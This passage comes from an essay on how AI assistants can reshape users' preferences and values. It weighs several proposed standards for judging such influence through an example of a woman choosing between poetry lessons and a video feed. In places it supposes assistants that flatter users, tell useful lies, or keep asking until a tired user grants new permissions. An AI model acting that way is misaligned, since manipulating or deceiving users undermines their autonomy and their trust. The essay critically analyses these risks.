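With the researchers' usual settings of *λ* = 0.1, *w* = 0.05 and *v* = 0.002, she is 0.04 behind if the assistant doesn't influence her, 0.08 behind if *α* is 0.1, and 0.24 behind if *α* is 0.5. Making the assistant update five times as fast reduces the 0.24 to 0.08. Tomašev and colleagues call *α* "alignment strength", but note that this is an unusual use of the term. In their model, *α* measures how strongly the assistant influences its user, and any such influence increases the error.

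They also describe a trust trap, in which people in the model use an assistant more when its record matches their values, even if neither suits their circumstances. A flattering assistant makes the trap harder to escape because its users fail to notice when its record is out of date.

An assistant like this could hinder the poetry lessons by recommending comedies to the woman just as she was starting to enjoy poems. It could also help her resist the feed. But if everyone around her had taken up the feed, her resistance would be a failure to adapt under the model, because *E* is the standard by assumption. The researchers acknowledge this limit and say people may sometimes have a moral duty to resist what their society is doing. In the model, *E* also changes independently of the assistants, but real assistants would probably affect which values worked best if nearly everyone used them. If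 the woman's friends talked only about videos, for example, she would have a practical reason to watch them.

### Standards that do not come from current tastes

Designers could instead decide what is worth crediting before looking at anyone's ratings. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) recommends "thick" models of value, which record why people care about something and how it fits into their lives. An ordinary list of preferences can show that the woman chose the feed over a phone call, but not whether she wanted company or just couldn't stop.

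Their main example is an interview method developed by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues. A chatbot asks people about a difficult decision, such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some people start with a slogan or a Bible quotation. The chatbot then asks what they would pay attention to when choosing an answer, and they may mention whether the girl could talk to an older person she trusts. Afterwards, people judge whether someone who moved from one such consideration to another would have become wiser, and the method combines these judgements into a graph. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent thought the process and its result were fair. That is good evidence that people would accept the method, but it doesn't show that the graph identifies wiser values.

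Interviewed in this way, the poetry reader might say she looks for lines that make her notice things she had overlooked. The scroller might say she wants to keep up with her friends, which would be a reason to help her see them, or she might say only that another video had started. These answers would be a reason to credit the poetry and not the feed. However, Edelman and colleagues also list tastes, along with fads and addictions, among the things a good model should separate from values, so a strict filter could discard the woman's love of poetry as well as her craving for videos.

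Edelman and colleagues say they want to fix only the form that values take, as grammar does for sentences, and leave people free to decide the content. This is a reasonable aim, but a rule that excludes tastes already affects the content. They criticize theories of idealized preference for relying on judgements from outside the theory, yet anyone using their approach must also decide which considerations belong to a good life. The language model that conducts the interviews could also influence the answers. Edelman and colleagues warn that after long conversations with an AI, it is hard to separate what people wanted from what the model suggested. They describe thick models as still mostly theoretical.

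Kazeev and Phan propose a smaller set of standards that designers can check against something other than approval. An AI should solve the user's problem competently, accurately, honestly and lawfully. They treat honesty as a strict limit because a system that aimed only at good outcomes would learn to tell useful lies. For example, a poetry teacher might keep a bored pupil in the class by falsely telling her she was making wonderful progress. If she came to love poetry as a result, the lie would be a success judged by her ratings, but Kazeev and Phan would not allow it.

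Above this minimum, they let people's values differ unless outside evidence shows that one side is right. The choice between poetry and comedy seems to be such a case, so their standards would permit the lessons without crediting them. They criticize compulsive scrolling because companies have designed their products to exploit this momentary choice at the expense of what people say they value. But they measure competence by the user's own goal. If the woman came to want to watch as many videos as possible, an honest and lawful feed could serve that goal very competently. Their standards would not show whether the feed had given her the goal.

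Critics could also object that honesty and the rule of law are the values of a particular culture. Kazeev and Phan accept that any defence of them comes from some tradition, but reply that accuracy depends on the facts and competence on results, whatever the population prefers. This reply is convincing for accuracy, but there is no such external standard for choosing between a poem and a comedy.

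*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) relies on capabilities, as Sen and Nussbaum did. In economies where AI can do much of the intellectual work, a system might become very good at satisfying wants it helped create. Ruan therefore values a system by how much it adds to people's lasting capabilities to flourish, compared with what would have happened otherwise. Those capabilities include having real options, understanding the consequences, being able to refuse, leave, or revise one's aims, and having a say in how the system works.

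The lessons do well by this standard if the woman can leave the class and remains free to lose interest in poetry later, and the feed does badly if it is hard to leave. Someone content with the feed may never have tried to leave it, but a researcher could test how hard leaving is by switching the app off for a month with her consent. Ruan also holds that gains elsewhere cannot make up for a serious loss of agency. So if the feed took away the woman's ability to stop, nine years of videos rated at 8 would not make up for that loss, although they would in the yearly sum.

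Somebody still has to decide which losses are serious. Ruan wants the people affected to take part, with open procedures, independent checks and a right to challenge the result. This is better than leaving the decision to the company that runs the feed. But if 70 of a town's 100 residents were content to keep scrolling, they might vote that being able to put down a phone is not very important. The system would then have influenced the standard through the voters. Ruan's main headings for well-being (physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary) are open to additions, but it is not obvious where learning to read poetry would fit among the current ones.

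### Asking people which changes they want

Kanwal and Tran call their requirements meta-preferences, but designers could also use the woman's own wishes about which tastes to have. If she scored each change of taste, as Carroll and colleagues suggested, their most cautious objective would permit the lessons only if she wanted them very strongly. She could instead set permissions before she started using an assistant, listing the changes it might encourage, those it should ask about first, and those it must avoid. She might allow it to interest her in poetry and forbid it to give her any habit she would find hard to break. A mild wish to be better read would then be enough to permit the lessons, and the feed would be forbidden however highly she later rated it.

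This approach is very attractive because she supplies the standard herself. But she can only list changes she has thought of, so a woman who had never imagined learning to read would not ask for it. If she gave general permission to widen her interests, the assistant could use it to justify showing her endless clips about volcanoes as well as poems. Her upbringing will also have shaped her wishes. A wife brought up to obey her husband might ask the assistant to make her more obedient, and Edelman and colleagues would say that we can't tell from her meta-preferences whether to respect that request.

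An assistant that profits from changing her would also have a reason to change her permissions. Suppose it asks every Sunday whether she would like to try the feed, and each time there is an independent one-in-twenty chance that she is tired enough to agree. The probability that she agrees at least once in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93 per cent. If the assistant could ask only once a year, and she had to give the same answer again a month later, the probability would be one in 400. These restrictions protect her from weak moments, but not from an assistant that slowly changes her mind over the year.

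Making the permissions permanent would prevent that, but it would also bind her to wishes she might outgrow. Someone who at twenty forbade any change that might make her less ambitious could still be living under that rule at fifty. If she can revise her permissions, she will do so as a person the assistant has helped to form. Reviewing them from time to time with a friend or teacher who gained nothing from her decision would help. Mill's reason for opposing a monopoly on teaching applies here too, since she is more likely to notice what the assistant has done to her standards if she learned some of them from someone else.
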